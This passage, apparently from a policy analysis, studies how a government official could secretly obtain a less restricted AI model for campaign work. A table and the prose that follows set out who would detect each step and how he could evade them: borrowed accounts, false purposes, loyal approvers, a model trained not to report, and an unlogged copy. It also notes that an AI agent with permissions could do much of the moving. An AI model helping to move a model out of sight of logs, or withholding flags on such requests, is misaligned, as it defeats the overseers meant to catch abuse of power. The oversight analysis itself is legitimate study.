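Giving the official a less restricted model may take only minutes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and a more restricted version, Fable 5.1, to the public. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In a state project set up like this, one administrator or AI agent could give the official the less restricted version by changing a setting. The table shows who else would learn of his plan if all the measures were in force.

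| What happens | Who else becomes involved | How the official could avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| He requests an account | Three approvers, who see a written purpose | Borrow the director's account |
| The director presses an approver to sign | The inspector general and a committee, through her next statement | Have loyal approvers appointed beforehand |
| The account opens | Fifty informed staff, fifteen of them working for Congress | Give a false purpose |
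| He asks for campaign strategy | Possibly an inspector, if the model flags the request | Use a version trained not to report |
| The model does the work | Inspectors, whose tools compare his requests with his duties | Run a copy on machines that keep no log |

Borrowing the director's account is the easiest way around the approvers, because nobody has to open a new account. The fifty staff would see only that the director was using the model more than usual. The logs would show much more, including questions about which voters are likely to change their minds, which the director has no official reason to ask. If inspectors searched the logs every week, they could find these requests within days.

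Running a copy of the model elsewhere would let the official avoid the logs, but someone would have to move it and set up the machines. An AI agent with the right permissions could do much of this. Without such an agent, he would have to bring in at least one technician, who might ask why the copy had to be secret.

If the president had filled every executive branch post with loyalists, the approvers would sign and the inspector general might ignore the logs. The fifteen people who work for Congress would still see the account and could tell a committee the same day, but they could not close it themselves.
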